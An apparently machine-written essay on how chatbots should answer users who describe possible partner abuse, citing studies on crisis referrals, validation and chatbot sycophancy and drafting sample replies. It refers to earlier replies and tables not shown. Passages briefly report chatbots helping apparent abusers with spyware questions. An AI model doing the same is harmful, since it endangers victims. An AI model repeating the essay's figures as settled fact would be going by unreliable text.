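Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterward, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One participant was frustrated because it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and then went to sleep. But 20% sought professional care after the conversation, and another 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. The survey is biased because it excludes anyone who called a helpline and never opened a chatbot, and over half of the participants had never tried a helpline.

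For 40% of them, the crisis had started with a problem involving another person, such as a partner's infidelity or a family fight. One participant wrote, "I don't have any support besides my boyfriend," but the boyfriend was the person they were having problems with. A third of the sample had chosen AI because they feared people would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to be a burden. A referral sends such users back to what they were avoiding without giving them a reason to expect better this time.

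Expecting that help won't work can keep people from seeking it. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* tested a tool that encourages people at risk of suicide to use crisis services. In the follow-up survey, no participant reported using one, although daily surveys recorded three uses. The most common reason for not using them, given in 46% of answers, was that participants didn't think it would help. Only 20% of answers mentioned too much time and effort.

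People follow referrals from a human more often. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers whom a US crisis line had referred to health care. Of these, 41.9% went. Callers already in treatment were more likely to go than those who were not (76.7% against 26.1%), and insured callers were more likely to go than uninsured ones (59.6% against 35.6%). All of them had already called for help, so 26.1% probably overestimates how many users without a therapist would find one because a chatbot suggested it.

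### What makes a referral specific

Naming a service is not enough. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every offer of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots named a particular resource, such as a crisis line with its number, in 99.8% of first referrals. They urged the user to get help in 8,818 later replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 2.0% of those.

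The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped at the first. Chatbots that stopped sooner presented themselves as the user's support more often. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 told the user, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That reply doesn't abandon the user, but if her only other support is the boyfriend she is having problems with, it could make the chatbot her only support. Because the user was simulated, the study can't show which approach real people would prefer.

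A specific referral explains what the service does and why it fits this user, and it makes clear what the assistant can still help with. Compare reply B's version with one for the same woman:

- Boilerplate: "A therapist could help you work through your concerns."
- Specific: "A domestic abuse helpline can talk through whether this is part of a pattern, and you don't have to be planning to leave. I'm suggesting that before a therapist because your question is about how he treats you. Would anything make it hard to call, like him checking your phone? We can also keep going through what happened here."

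The second version tells her something she may not have known, since many people assume that these helplines are only for those who have been physically hurt or are ready to leave. It presents his behavior as the reason for calling. The question about obstacles gives her a chance to say that she can't talk at home, or that she called once and it didn't help. The last sentence makes it clear that she can keep talking to the chatbot even if she declines.

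A therapist may also be the wrong service for the user's problem. Marsden, Hegarty and Humphreys note in *Hopes and Experiences of Women Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* that most psychologists lack the specialist experience of domestic violence counselors, and some of the women they interviewed felt that their psychologist had mirrored the abuse. In the English study of young people, the wrong kind of counseling sometimes did harm, including by escalating the abuse. For a user who asks whether her boss is a narcissist, a union or an employment adviser may be more useful than a therapist or a helpline. A therapist might be very helpful to an adult trying to make sense of a parent's behavior years later, and an assistant can explain why.

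No experiment has compared these two kinds of referral for questions about a partner, parent or boss. The nearest evidence is *Breaking down barriers to a suicide prevention helpline*, a randomized trial of a brief online intervention for high-risk visitors to a helpline's website who were hesitant to make contact. The intervention could not ensure that visitors used the link to the helpline straight away, but they said they were more likely to get in touch later. This is modest support for asking about obstacles, because people often don't do what they say they will, and these visitors were in much greater danger than most people who ask about a narcissist.

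Specific advice can also be wrong in more ways than "see a therapist" can. An assistant that promises a free, confidential service open all night may be mistaken about any of those details. The woman who avoided 988 already knew that a crisis line may look up a caller's location, so a promise of complete privacy would have given her good reason to ignore the rest of the reply.

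## When does declining to name abuse invalidate the user?

An assistant that declines to call a man an abuser invalidates the woman asking about him if it also treats his acts as a matter of opinion. A woman whose partner abuses her has often heard from him that she exaggerates or provoked the abuse, and an even-handed reply can sound like the same message from someone who ought to be neutral.

*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on messages written by therapists. In one, a woman says that she sometimes has bruises after fights with her husband, who tells her she is overreacting. An assistant that answered "You may both remember these fights differently" would be arguing for the husband's version without evidence, since he isn't in the conversation.

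### Why victims doubt their own account

Many people in abusive relationships don't know what to call what their partners do. *A Latent Class Analysis of Reproductive Coercion Experiences* describes earlier research with women who lived in a domestic violence shelter or used its services. For them, recognizing violence was like a "wavering line in the sand", because they could say which behavior was intolerable but tended to move the line when it came from a partner. Some found it easier not to count a partner's behavior as violence if he had never done certain other things they considered intolerable.

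Declining to name abuse is more invalidating when the user believes that abuse means physical violence. In *Affective Barriers to Accessing Professionalized Intimate Partner Violence Services Among LGBTQ People*, an Australian study, that belief often kept participants from recognizing their partners' abuse. Nine participants did not consistently call their experience partner violence, even when physical violence was a large part of it, because the usual picture of an abusive couple left out people like them. For 11 participants, having no name for the experience made it seem abnormal and made them feel more isolated.

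A user who writes "he's never hit me, but" may be asking whether their partner's other behavior counts as abuse. *The psychological subtype of intimate partner violence* suggests that it should. Across 45 studies of women, psychological violence from a partner was associated with more post-traumatic stress, with a large effect size of 0.90 standard deviations. The figure for men was 0.54, from only four studies. These associations don't establish that psychological violence caused the stress, and some participants may also have suffered physical violence. Still, an assistant that called only physical violence "abusive" would repeat the mistake that keeps many victims from recognizing their situation.

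### What survivors hear when they tell someone

The criminologist Sarah Ullman developed the Social Reactions Questionnaire, which measures how often survivors report that people responded in particular ways when told about an assault. Thoresen, Blix and colleagues (2025), in *Social reactions to disclosure and perceived social support*, gave a 15-item version to 173 women in Norway who had been sexually assaulted in the previous six months and had told somebody. The questionnaire has one scale for positive reactions and two for negative ones. "Turning against" covers blame, stigma and treating the survivor like a child. "Unsupportive acknowledgment" covers people who accept what happened but take control, change the subject or need comforting themselves.

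| What other people did | Scale | Women who met it at least sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| Said it wasn't her fault | Positive | 85.0% |
| Gave information and discussed options | Positive | 65.3% |
| Tried to take control of her decisions | Unsupportive acknowledgment | 47.7% |
| Got so angry at the perpetrator that she had to calm them down | Unsupportive acknowledgment | 40.5% |
| Told her to stop thinking about it | Unsupportive acknowledgment | 35.4% |
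| Treated her differently in a way that made her uncomfortable | Turning against | 34.1% |
| Said she could have done more to prevent it | Turning against | 29.5% |

Women who received more of either negative reaction had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The researchers then adjusted for the other reactions, general social support, and details of the assault and the woman's history. Each extra point of unsupportive acknowledgment was still associated with 0.36 more points of post-traumatic stress (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.57), with both measured on scales from 0 to 4. The estimate for turning against fell to about zero. This doesn't show that blame is harmless, because largely the same women received both reactions (the two scales correlated at 0.70), and a sample of 173 can't separate them well.

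A meta-analysis of 51 studies by Emily Dworkin and others, including Ullman, found similar results. In the University of Washington's *Avoid these phrases when trying to help an assault survivor*, Dworkin explains that survivors had worse mental health if people had blamed them, pulled away or told them it was no big deal. To the researchers' surprise, distracting survivors or advising them not to think about the assault seemed to be among the most harmful reactions, possibly worse than blame, even though people who reacted this way usually meant well. Attempts to control the survivor's recovery, such as saying "you have to get therapy", were also linked to worse mental health.

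Tirone, Orlowska and colleagues (2021), in *The association between social support and posttraumatic stress symptoms*, combined 29 studies of 6,510 adults, most of whom had survived sexual assault or violence from a partner. Negative reactions to disclosure correlated with worse post-traumatic stress at 0.35, accounting for about 12% of the variation in symptoms. The correlation for positive reactions was 0.04, no different from zero. People who generally felt they had supportive people around them tended to have fewer symptoms (−0.28).

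Research on partner violence alone shows the same lopsided result. *An Attempt to Conceptualize the Phenomenon of Stigma* summarizes a 2019 study of 173 people by Woerner, Wyatt and Sullivan. Those who had received mostly negative reactions had the worst depression and post-traumatic stress, while those who had received few reactions of any kind did no worse than those who had received many positive ones. If this carries over to chatbots, developers should focus more on keeping minimizing remarks out of replies than on finding the most comforting wording.

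Nearly all of this research is correlational, though. People with severe symptoms may get worse reactions, or may notice and remember bad ones more. They may also receive more comfort, which would hide its benefits. In the Norwegian sample, women who had gone to a sexual assault center reported both more positive reactions and more symptoms, presumably because those in the worst state were the most likely to go.

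The Norwegian questionnaire also has no item for a person who listened and took the survivor seriously but didn't use the word "abuse", so we can't use it to judge whether reply D would hurt anyone. It is more informative about reply C, since "try to see how this looks to him" is close to blame, and about a reply that steers a frightened woman towards yoga and a hobby. Reply A isn't safe either, because being furious with her partner and ordering her to leave him are both on the unsupportive list.

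We don't know how much a chatbot's reaction matters compared with a sister's. The chatbot's may hurt less, since the user has no relationship with it to lose. According to *Disclosure of Intimate Partner Violence to Informal Social Support Network Members*, most victims tell at least one friend, relative or other person they know. But some try the chatbot first, and a dismissive answer could discourage them from telling anyone else. There is also less evidence about abuse by parents than by partners, because only one of the 29 studies that Tirone and colleagues combined focused on violence by family members. There is almost no evidence about abuse by bosses.

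### Does it help to call it abuse?

Survivors often say that declining to name abuse invalidates the person describing it. In *If I'd Had Something Like SAFE at the Time*, a study of what women exposed to partner violence want from online support, survivors described abuse that began so gradually that they recognized it only late in the relationship or after leaving. They valued professionals who named the abuse, because this helped them see the relationship clearly, and they considered that awareness necessary for getting out. One woman thought that with a support app, "maybe I would've left him after a week of living together".

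She may be right, but hindsight makes warnings look more persuasive than they were. A week after moving in, she might have closed the app and decided that it didn't understand him. Interviews with survivors also miss women who heard the word too early and stopped talking to whoever used it.

Evidence that naming abuse burdens people is harder to find. The closest is *Informal Social Reactions to College Women's Disclosure of Intimate Partner Violence* (Edwards, Dardis and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 139 students in relationships that were abusive at the time. Women whose friends or family had told them to leave were more inclined to leave, but they also had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after the researchers accounted for how severe the abuse was. The advice may have added pressure, or friends may say "leave him" to the women who seem most distressed.

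Saying "that was abusive," however, describes an act without telling the user to leave. The women in the shelter research could already identify behavior they found intolerable, but whether they held a partner to those limits changed. Naming the act gives such a woman something firm to compare with her own limits, without requiring her to decide anything about her partner right away. She can also still talk about the good days, as several of the women Marsden and colleagues interviewed wanted to do. Nobody has run an experiment in which some users get a reply containing the word "abusive" and others get the same reply without it.

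### What the US hotline says about narcissism

Some people who contact the US National Domestic Violence Hotline say that they have experienced narcissistic abuse. In response, the hotline's *Narcissism vs. Abuse* describes abuse as a pattern of behavior that gives one partner more power and control through physical, sexual, financial, emotional or technological means, and narcissism as a personality disorder. A person can abuse a partner without having the disorder, and people who have it can be supportive partners who want an equal relationship.

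This is close to the distinction between conduct labels and clinical labels, and it lets the Hotline call behavior abusive without diagnosing anyone. For instance, gaslighting counts as abuse when someone uses it to control a partner, whatever the abuser's personality.

The page then goes too far by suggesting that abusers target one partner and charm everyone else, whereas people with the disorder treat many people badly. It says that if several people have had similar experiences with someone, he probably has a mental health condition and is not abusive. By that rule, a man who had terrorized three girlfriends in a row would count as ill rather than abusive. The rule also conflicts with the page's own statement that people with the disorder can behave abusively. The page could reassure a woman who learns that her partner's ex-wife was also afraid of him, when that should make her more worried.

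The Hotline's page also opens awkwardly, saying of narcissistic abuse that it is "very understandable to believe such a thing exists". This presumably means that narcissism doesn't cause abuse. But a reader who found the term on one of the Facebook pages that Howard and Adan studied, and felt sane for the first time in years, could easily think that the Hotline doubts her experience. Even specialists can decline a label clumsily, though this page is general information for the public, and an advocate on the phone may handle the question much better.

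### How chatbots respond to accounts of abuse

Shah and colleagues tested six models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, so their results are mainly of historical interest. They scored 30 replies from each model to messages about several kinds of emergency, including domestic violence. Claude named the danger in every reply and Gemini in about 83%, but ChatGPT, Grok and Llama did so in fewer than half. ChatGPT expressed empathy in every reply, including those that didn't name the danger.

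The replies to the woman with the bruises were mostly good. DeepSeek told her that physical harm is never acceptable and that she was not overreacting. Claude said that no one should experience physical harm in a relationship, whatever her husband said about overreacting. The published excerpts contain no speculation about his personality and no suggestion that the fights had two sides. The chatbots had only her account, but I can't think of a clinician who would want them to wait for her husband's before responding this way.

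That message was written to be unambiguous, but many real accounts are ambiguous. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, took 475 posts from a Reddit relationship-advice forum, each with one narrator and one partner. They rewrote each post to cover all four gender combinations and asked four models whether each version described partner violence. The table shows how often each model answered "yes" for the two versions with a man and a woman.

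| Model | Woman describes a man | Man describes a woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% |

GPT and Grok were somewhat less likely to recognize violence when a man described a woman's behavior in an otherwise identical story. The difference was under one point for Gemini and Llama. A man who asks whether his wife is abusive may already expect people to laugh at him, so even a small bias against him is unwelcome.

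The gap between models is much larger. Gemini and Llama answered "yes" about twice as often as GPT and Grok, so whether a user hears that the behavior is abusive may depend more on which model they use than on anyone's gender. We can't tell which models were more accurate, because no experts had judged the posts. The researchers also counted "unclear" as not "yes", which groups answers that reasonably called for more information with answers that missed the abuse. The paper gives the version of GPT inconsistently, and Gemini's results for the two same-sex versions are identical on all ten measures, which looks like a copying error.

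In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond when the abuse is already known. Technology-facilitated abuse means using phones, accounts, trackers or similar tools to monitor or harass a partner, so the woman whose partner reads her phone may be experiencing it. They collected real and realistic questions and put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots made for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. They told the two general models that the user was a victim and that her safety came first.

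Experts found something inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in 86% of the 268 replies they checked. Some of the advice was useless, such as using a VPN (a service that hides a user's internet address) against spyware already on the phone. The most common safety failures were that the models didn't warn the user against tipping off the abuser (88 cases) and didn't mention that a change such as a new password could make the abuse worse (80 cases).

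The team then asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse how confident they would be in following the replies and how difficult it would be. Participants rated Aimee best on both, but the experts had judged 74% of its replies unsafe, the worst result of the four. Participants rated the replies that experts considered perfect no higher than the others, although there were only 22 of these. Survivors can tell whether advice is clear and kind, but they may be unable to tell that a warning is missing.

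Participants noticed some dangers themselves. Their comments mentioned fear of making the partner angrier 72 times. One said that getting her own phone plan would be hard because her spouse paid the bills, and that it could lead to an argument about why she wanted one. Participants also complained 71 times that a reply was overwhelming. Of those complaints, 41 were about Ruth, which once answered a plea for help with 692 words.

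Another 68 participants raised emotional concerns, such as panic or being unable to think clearly. Prakash and colleagues conclude that survivors prefer empathetic, encouraging language to a neutral tone. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same advice in different tones. The comment they quote is about how stressful it would be to act on the advice, which supports keeping replies short at least as much as making them warm.

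### The case for holding back

An assistant that names abuse can be wrong about who is abusing whom. One question in the collection by Prakash and colleagues came from someone whose wife was recording audio of them and their parents at home, around the clock. An assistant can't tell from one sentence by one spouse why she was recording. It may well have been surveillance, but a woman whose husband threatens her when nobody else is around might also leave a recorder running, and the same researchers advise victims to document abuse discreetly.

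Abusive people can also seek confirmation that they are the victim. I don't know of any count of how often they ask chatbots for this, but they do use chatbots in other ways. Of the 193 questions that Prakash and colleagues selected, 54 looked like they might come from abusers, including one about which spyware works on a recent iPhone. All four chatbots gave some help with such questions, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of them. The National Domestic Violence Hotline has a page called "Am I Hurting My Partner?", so at least some people who cause harm are willing to ask themselves that question. If a chatbot tells such a person "you are being abused", they may stop asking it.

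Naming acts instead of people reduces the risk that an abuser will use the chatbot's words against his victim, but doesn't remove it. Suppose a man writes that his wife screams at him, locks herself in the bedroom and once scratched his face. Every word could be true, and she could have scratched him because he was holding her down. If the chatbot replied "Your wife is an abuser", he could use that against her. He could also use "scratching someone's face is violence", though it would be less useful to him. It would be better for the chatbot to ask what happened just before she scratched him, whether he is afraid of her, and what each of them does when the other says no. He could lie in his answers, but he wouldn't have a conclusion from the chatbot to show her.

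The assistant should ask women the same questions. If it asked only men, on the theory that men are more often dangerous, it would add to the bias that Prama and colleagues found, and male victims would have to prove themselves before getting any help.

The most practical objection to naming abuse is that it can start a fight. A woman who has just read "you are living with an abuser" may confront her partner that evening. In the running example, he reads her phone, so he could find the conversation even if she says nothing. The National Domestic Violence Hotline lets visitors leave its website by pressing the Escape key twice, but a chat usually stays in the app's history.

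The risk that he will read the chat is a good reason to avoid dramatic verdicts and to ask early whether he can see the screen, but it is a weaker reason to be vague. If he is dangerous, "a helpline could talk this through with you" might enrage him just as much as "that was abusive", and the vague version leaves her less prepared for his anger.

### When he has choked her and threatened to kill her

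Suppose the woman describes worse treatment: "He still reads my phone and mocks me. Last night he put his hands around my throat and squeezed. He says he'll kill me if I leave. Is he a narcissist?"

Shah and colleagues give that same threat as an example of a high-risk disclosure, to which clinicians respond by assessing how immediate the danger is and putting safety measures in place. Choking is also an emergency, because it can cut off blood or air to the brain within seconds and can cause serious injuries that leave no mark on the skin.

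Reply B would now be negligent and reply C dangerous. Reply D would fail too, because "this could be part of a controlling pattern" expresses a doubt that no longer makes sense. If he did what she describes, it was violence, and no fuller account of the relationship would turn it into something else. A better reply would be:

"He choked you and threatened to kill you. That is violence, and you could be in serious danger. Are you away from him right now? If he's nearby or you feel unsafe, call 911. Choking can cause injuries you can't see, so please get medical care now, even if you feel fine. The National Domestic Violence Hotline can help you plan what to do next, including how to leave safely. He reads your phone, so if possible, use one he can't check, and don't tell him you're planning anything. I can't tell whether he's a narcissist, but my advice is the same either way."

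Every part of this referral addresses something she wrote, so it isn't boilerplate. A user outside the United States would need a different number. If the man were her boss, she would still need the emergency number and the doctor, but a domestic violence hotline might be the wrong next call.

The diagnosis is irrelevant to her decision because learning it would not change what she should do. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, the probability that her partner has the disorder ranged from 5% to 83%. At either extreme, she needs a safe place, a medical examination and a plan. A confirmed diagnosis could even do harm if she took it to mean that he can't help it and needs her patience.

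Hearing only one side also matters less here. If she has invented the choking, the assistant has wasted some of her time and possibly a doctor's, but if she hasn't and it answers that relationships are complicated, she may decide to sleep at home. Even if half of all such messages were untrue, it would be right to answer them all as though they were true.

The advice an assistant leaves out also matters. If a woman whose partner reads her phone changes the passcode tonight, he might notice and ask her why. It may be better not to suggest the change, though it would be reasonable advice on most days.

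## What wording declines the label and keeps the user's trust?

Without the choking and the death threat, the woman's question allows a calmer answer. Reply D handled her original message fairly well. Reply E is a longer version that says more about control and offers a next step:

"Most people would feel humiliated if a partner mocked them in front of friends, and days of silence afterward can leave you wondering what you did wrong. Reading your phone without your agreement invades your privacy, and if it has made you watch what you write, it's controlling, whatever his reasons. I can't tell from this whether he has a personality disorder, because jealousy or a bad temper could look the same, but you can decide what you'll accept without knowing. What happens when you ask him to stop? If you'd be afraid to ask, I wouldn't ask just to find out. A domestic abuse helpline can talk it through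 with you, ideally on a phone he can't check. If you wouldn't be afraid, you could pick a calm moment and tell him to stop reading your messages."

Some of this wording has experiments behind it and some has interviews. The rest is only plausible.

### Acknowledging the feeling

Reply E starts with the humiliation. The woman never said how she feels, so the assistant describes how most people would feel and lets her say whether she feels the same.

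Experimental evidence supports avoiding invalidation more strongly than it supports offering sympathy. In a 2011 experiment by Shenk and Fruzzetti, students did stressful arithmetic and got either validating or invalidating feedback. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that invalidated students felt worse as the experiment went on, and their heart rate and skin conductance (a sign of arousal) rose. Validated students' heart rate fell, their skin conductance rose less steeply, and their negative feelings did not change significantly.

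That comparison couldn't show whether validation had helped or invalidation had hurt. In *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues therefore added a group that got no feedback. They gave 90 healthy volunteers three rounds of mental arithmetic that nobody could finish in time. After each round, an experimenter told some that lots of people had felt the same way, and others that they shouldn't be so stressed. The rest typed their feelings into an online form.

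Invalidated participants felt less safe (3.27 on a four-point scale) than those who were validated (3.83) or who only filled in the form and got no feedback (3.77). They also made up eight of the ten people who wouldn't take part again. On both measures, validated participants did about as well as the no-feedback group. But people don't expect a form to answer, so a chatbot that ignored what the woman had just told it might do worse.

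Anger at another person is closer to her situation than arithmetic. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) describes three experiments in which 307 students recalled something that had made them very angry, such as an unfaithful partner or a quarrel with their parents. Students who heard responses like "Of course you'd be angry about that" recovered their positive mood while they talked, but those who heard "That doesn't sound like anger" did not. Negative emotions did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the woman may feel understood and still be just as upset.

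In their own experiment, Kuo and colleagues had a computer give the feedback, which makes the setup a little more like talking to a chatbot. They asked 126 students to imagine being rejected. The computer then validated some students' main emotion by telling them that 90% of other people had reported the same one, and told the rest that only 10% had. Among students who found their emotions harder to manage, validation raised positive feelings more if the emotion was shame or sadness, but less if it was fear. Only eight students in the validating condition mainly felt anger or disgust, so the results provide little evidence about how a furious user would react.

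Therapists have a more detailed scheme. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behavior therapy, distinguished six levels of validation, and Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT* explains them for clinicians. A chatbot could apply them to the woman's message like this:

| Level of validation | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|
| Paying attention | Nothing separate, but getting her details right shows it |
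| Reflecting back what she said | "He mocks you, and then he won't speak to you for days." |
| Putting into words what she hasn't said | "Do you go over what you might have done wrong?" |
| Relating her reaction to her past | "If people have doubted you before, I can see why you want a definite answer." |
| Treating her reaction as normal | "Most people would feel humiliated by that." |
| Being genuine, without talking down to her | "That's a rotten way to treat someone." |

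None of these lines requires the assistant to agree that he is a narcissist. According to the guidance, clinicians who put something unsaid into words should phrase it as a question and be willing to be wrong. Reply E makes this kind of guess about the silence, so it says "can leave you wondering". The levels come from therapy, where the clinician can watch the client's face, so it is only plausible that they apply to a single chatbot reply.

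### Can a reply be warm without agreeing?

Models can write replies that soothe users without endorsing their interpretation. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. AI judges rated how much each reply soothed the user, offered a different way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's own interpretation. Across 8,930 replies, endorsing was almost unrelated to soothing (a correlation of 0.04).

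The friend and therapist roles both made the replies more soothing than the default. The friend role also made them endorse more, by 0.21 standard deviations, while the therapist role made them endorse less, by 0.10. When 94 US adults rated a sample of the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the friend averaged 2.87, the therapist 2.78 and the default 2.73. The friend and therapist ratings were close enough that the researchers treated them as equivalent.

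This partly supports reply E. The raters were reading replies to strangers, and the therapist still endorsed a fair amount, whereas reply E withholds the exact word the woman asked for. The raters also caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. They may have rated the replies equally because they didn't notice the difference, but a woman who asked a yes-or-no question will notice it.

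Automated tests can confuse warmth with agreement too. *FIGS* (2026) describes 50 pairs of replies that were equally warm but reached different conclusions, one sound and one flattering. The validation score from ELEPHANT, a widely used test of sycophancy, flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports the same problem with warm replies that told users they were at fault. For one family of models, ELEPHANT counted between 73% and 92% of these as validating. A developer who trained a model to lower that score could remove its sympathy without changing its verdicts.

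Warmth may increase trust less than one would expect. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment in which neither warmth nor tailoring the reply to the user's context had a significant effect on trust. People also may not come to a chatbot mainly for comfort. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal situation. Participants valued emotional support far more from someone close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 standard deviations), but valued practical advice about equally from both. One sentence of sympathy is probably enough for reply E.

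### Naming the acts and judging them

Sympathy can feel dismissive if it doesn't address what the person described. Greville-Harris and colleagues cite research on patients with unexplained symptoms, whose doctors sometimes called the symptoms normal without addressing their worries. Patients may then describe more symptoms to make the doctor listen. A user who is told only "that sounds really hard" might likewise add more incidents, and the assistant could mistake her frustration for stronger evidence against her partner.

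So in reply E the chatbot names the mocking, the silence and the phone. The evidence for this is qualitative and comes mainly from abuse survivors who valued professionals for naming what was happening to them.

The conditional judgment in reply E is "If you've started watching what you write because of it, that's controlling." The woman knows whether the condition is true, and the assistant doesn't. "If what you say is true, that's controlling" is also conditional, but it casts doubt on her honesty. Reply E's wording also gives her a test she can apply herself. If she writes to her friends as freely as ever, the phone-reading is still an invasion of privacy, but it may not be controlling her.

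An assistant can make some judgments without a condition. "If he mocks you in front of your friends, that may be hurtful" is silly when the user has just said that he does. An assistant that puts an "if" in front of everything will sound like a lawyer. All of this is plausible, but it needs testing, because a user who expects to be doubted may hear even a careful "if" as disbelief.

### Saying once what it cannot know

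In Reply E, the assistant judges the acts first, then admits that it can't identify a disorder and gives a reason that comes from her message. The evidence for this wording is indirect, though some of it is experimental. People in the forecasting studies accepted doubt more readily when it was informative about the situation, and in the refusal study, repeating the explanation did little for satisfaction. One sentence about the limit is therefore better than three, and the assistant shouldn't repeat it at the end.

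"You can decide what you'll accept without knowing" might keep a user's trust, but it won't suit everyone. Suppose the woman wants to know whether he can change, and believes that a narcissist can't. Telling her that the diagnosis doesn't matter would dismiss her main question. The assistant could instead say, "You'll probably learn more about whether he can change from what he does after you object than from a diagnosis." She can observe this herself, if it's safe to object.

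### One question and one next step

"What happens when you ask him to stop?" is useful because the advice depends on the answer. If he apologizes and stops for good, a conversation may be all they need. If he goes silent for another three days, the silence starts to look like a punishment for objecting. If he threatens her, she needs a safety plan. The answer to "How long have you been together?" would change the advice very little.

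The question should also be about him. To answer "Why would that make you so angry?", one of the invalidating responses in the Ohio State experiments, people have to defend their reaction. No experiment here shows that one question works better than three, but a user who asked for an answer could fairly complain about getting a list of questions instead.

Reply E offers two next steps, but only one will apply to her. In qualitative research, survivors of technology-facilitated abuse often found long replies overwhelming, which supports keeping the list short. The assistant also tells her what to say to her partner but leaves the wording to her. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed people who had asked AI how to handle a conversation. In close relationships, most wanted ideas they could put into their own words, because the AI's wording sounded like a machine.

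### When his side of it helps

Those interviews are also the best argument for including some explanation of why he behaves this way, which reply E leaves out. Wan and Hwang spoke to 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, in the summer of 2025. Many said friends and family back you whatever you do. One woman said her female friends would quickly decide "the guy's just not good", but she wanted an outsider to help her analyze what had happened.

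Several participants said AI had changed how they saw the other person. One had lost all her money to a scam while living away from home, and her parents' reaction felt like blame. The AI suggested that they were probably worried about her. She later explained her feelings to her parents, who were understanding, and she now tells them more. A blind man wanted to attend his grandfather's funeral, but his parents refused, and he believed they saw him as a burden. The AI suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and that he wouldn't be safe in the crowd. This made him more willing to talk to them and brought him closer to his family.

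In these stories, the AI had no more evidence that the parents meant well than reply A has that the partner is a narcissist. In both cases a chatbot guessed at someone's motives from one person's account. The guess that the parents meant well did less harm because it led to a conversation, and the woman who had been scammed could tell from her parents' response whether it was right. A woman whose partner punishes her for objecting can't check so easily, and if she believes her partner means well, she may put up with more mistreatment.

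In an ordinary quarrel, leaving out the other person's view also has a drawback. Cheng and colleagues found that their agreeable AI was less likely than the disagreeing one to mention the other person or consider their perspective. They suggest that this may be one reason its users were less willing to make amends.

Explaining the other person's side is most likely to help when the user asks for it, when the act could mean several things, and when the user isn't afraid of that person. A man who calls his mother a narcissist after one sharp remark about money may be glad to hear another explanation. The explanation grates when the chatbot gives it before acknowledging what happened, or uses it to excuse something that needs no explaining. The commenters who despised "fence sitters" had been asking for support against someone they feared or had left, whereas Wan and Hwang's participants had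 often come to AI because they doubted their own part in a quarrel.

For the woman, the assistant could say, "He may feel insecure around your friends, but that wouldn't make the mocking acceptable. Would it help to think about why he does it?" She can say no. Wan and Hwang's participants had all chosen to ask AI for this kind of help, yet about half thought it had made little or no difference to their relationships.

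### How good intentions go wrong

A developer could follow most of this advice and still produce an irritating reply. Each failure below comes with a fix that keeps whatever was reasonable about it.

| Failure | How it might read | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Long disclaimer | "As an AI, I'm not a mental health professional. I can't diagnose anyone, and I'm only hearing one side." | After discussing the acts: "I can't tell from this whether he has a personality disorder." |
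| Stock empathy | "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are valid." | "Most people would feel humiliated if a partner mocked them in front of friends." |
| False balance | "It sounds like you both struggle with communication." | "I don't know why he reads your phone. Without your agreement, it's wrong either way." |
| Question in place of an answer | "What makes you feel he might be a narcissist?" | "Mocking you like that is selfish and unkind. What happens when you ask him to stop?" |
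| Smuggled diagnosis | "I can't diagnose him, but he shows clear narcissistic traits, including low empathy." | "When he mocked you, he showed no regard for how you'd feel." |

Stock empathy is the hardest of these to catch because people like it. But a user who has seen "your feelings are valid" in response to four different problems knows that the phrase isn't specific to hers. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that human-written empathy varies far more than models' does.

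The question in the table is irritating because she has already answered it. She gave three reasons for her suspicion before she asked.

The smuggled diagnosis is the most misleading because it begins with the right disclaimer and then gives the verdict anyway. It may also sound more impartial than a plain yes. According to Stanford (2026), the AI in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rarely told people they were "right" and tended to agree in neutral, academic language. "Low empathy" sounds similarly clinical, although the assistant knows only that he mocked her.

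### "You're defending him"

Suppose she reads reply E and answers, "You're defending him. You said it could just be jealousy."

She has a point. Reply E said that the phone-reading was controlling "whatever his reasons", but then it brought up jealousy and a bad temper without saying that neither would excuse the mocking. The assistant meant them as reasons for doubt about a diagnosis, and she read them as excuses. It could reply:

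"I can see why it sounded like that. I listed reasons he might have, and I should have said that none of them would make it okay to mock you or read your phone. I still can't tell whether he has a personality disorder. Have other people taken his side?"

The first sentence accepts that her reading was reasonable. "I'm not defending him" would be true, but it would start an argument about what she had heard. "You're absolutely right, and I apologize" would concede too much, because she is right about the wording but not necessarily about the disorder. In the spirit of Linehan's scheme, the last question is a guess at something she hasn't said, and it may be wrong.

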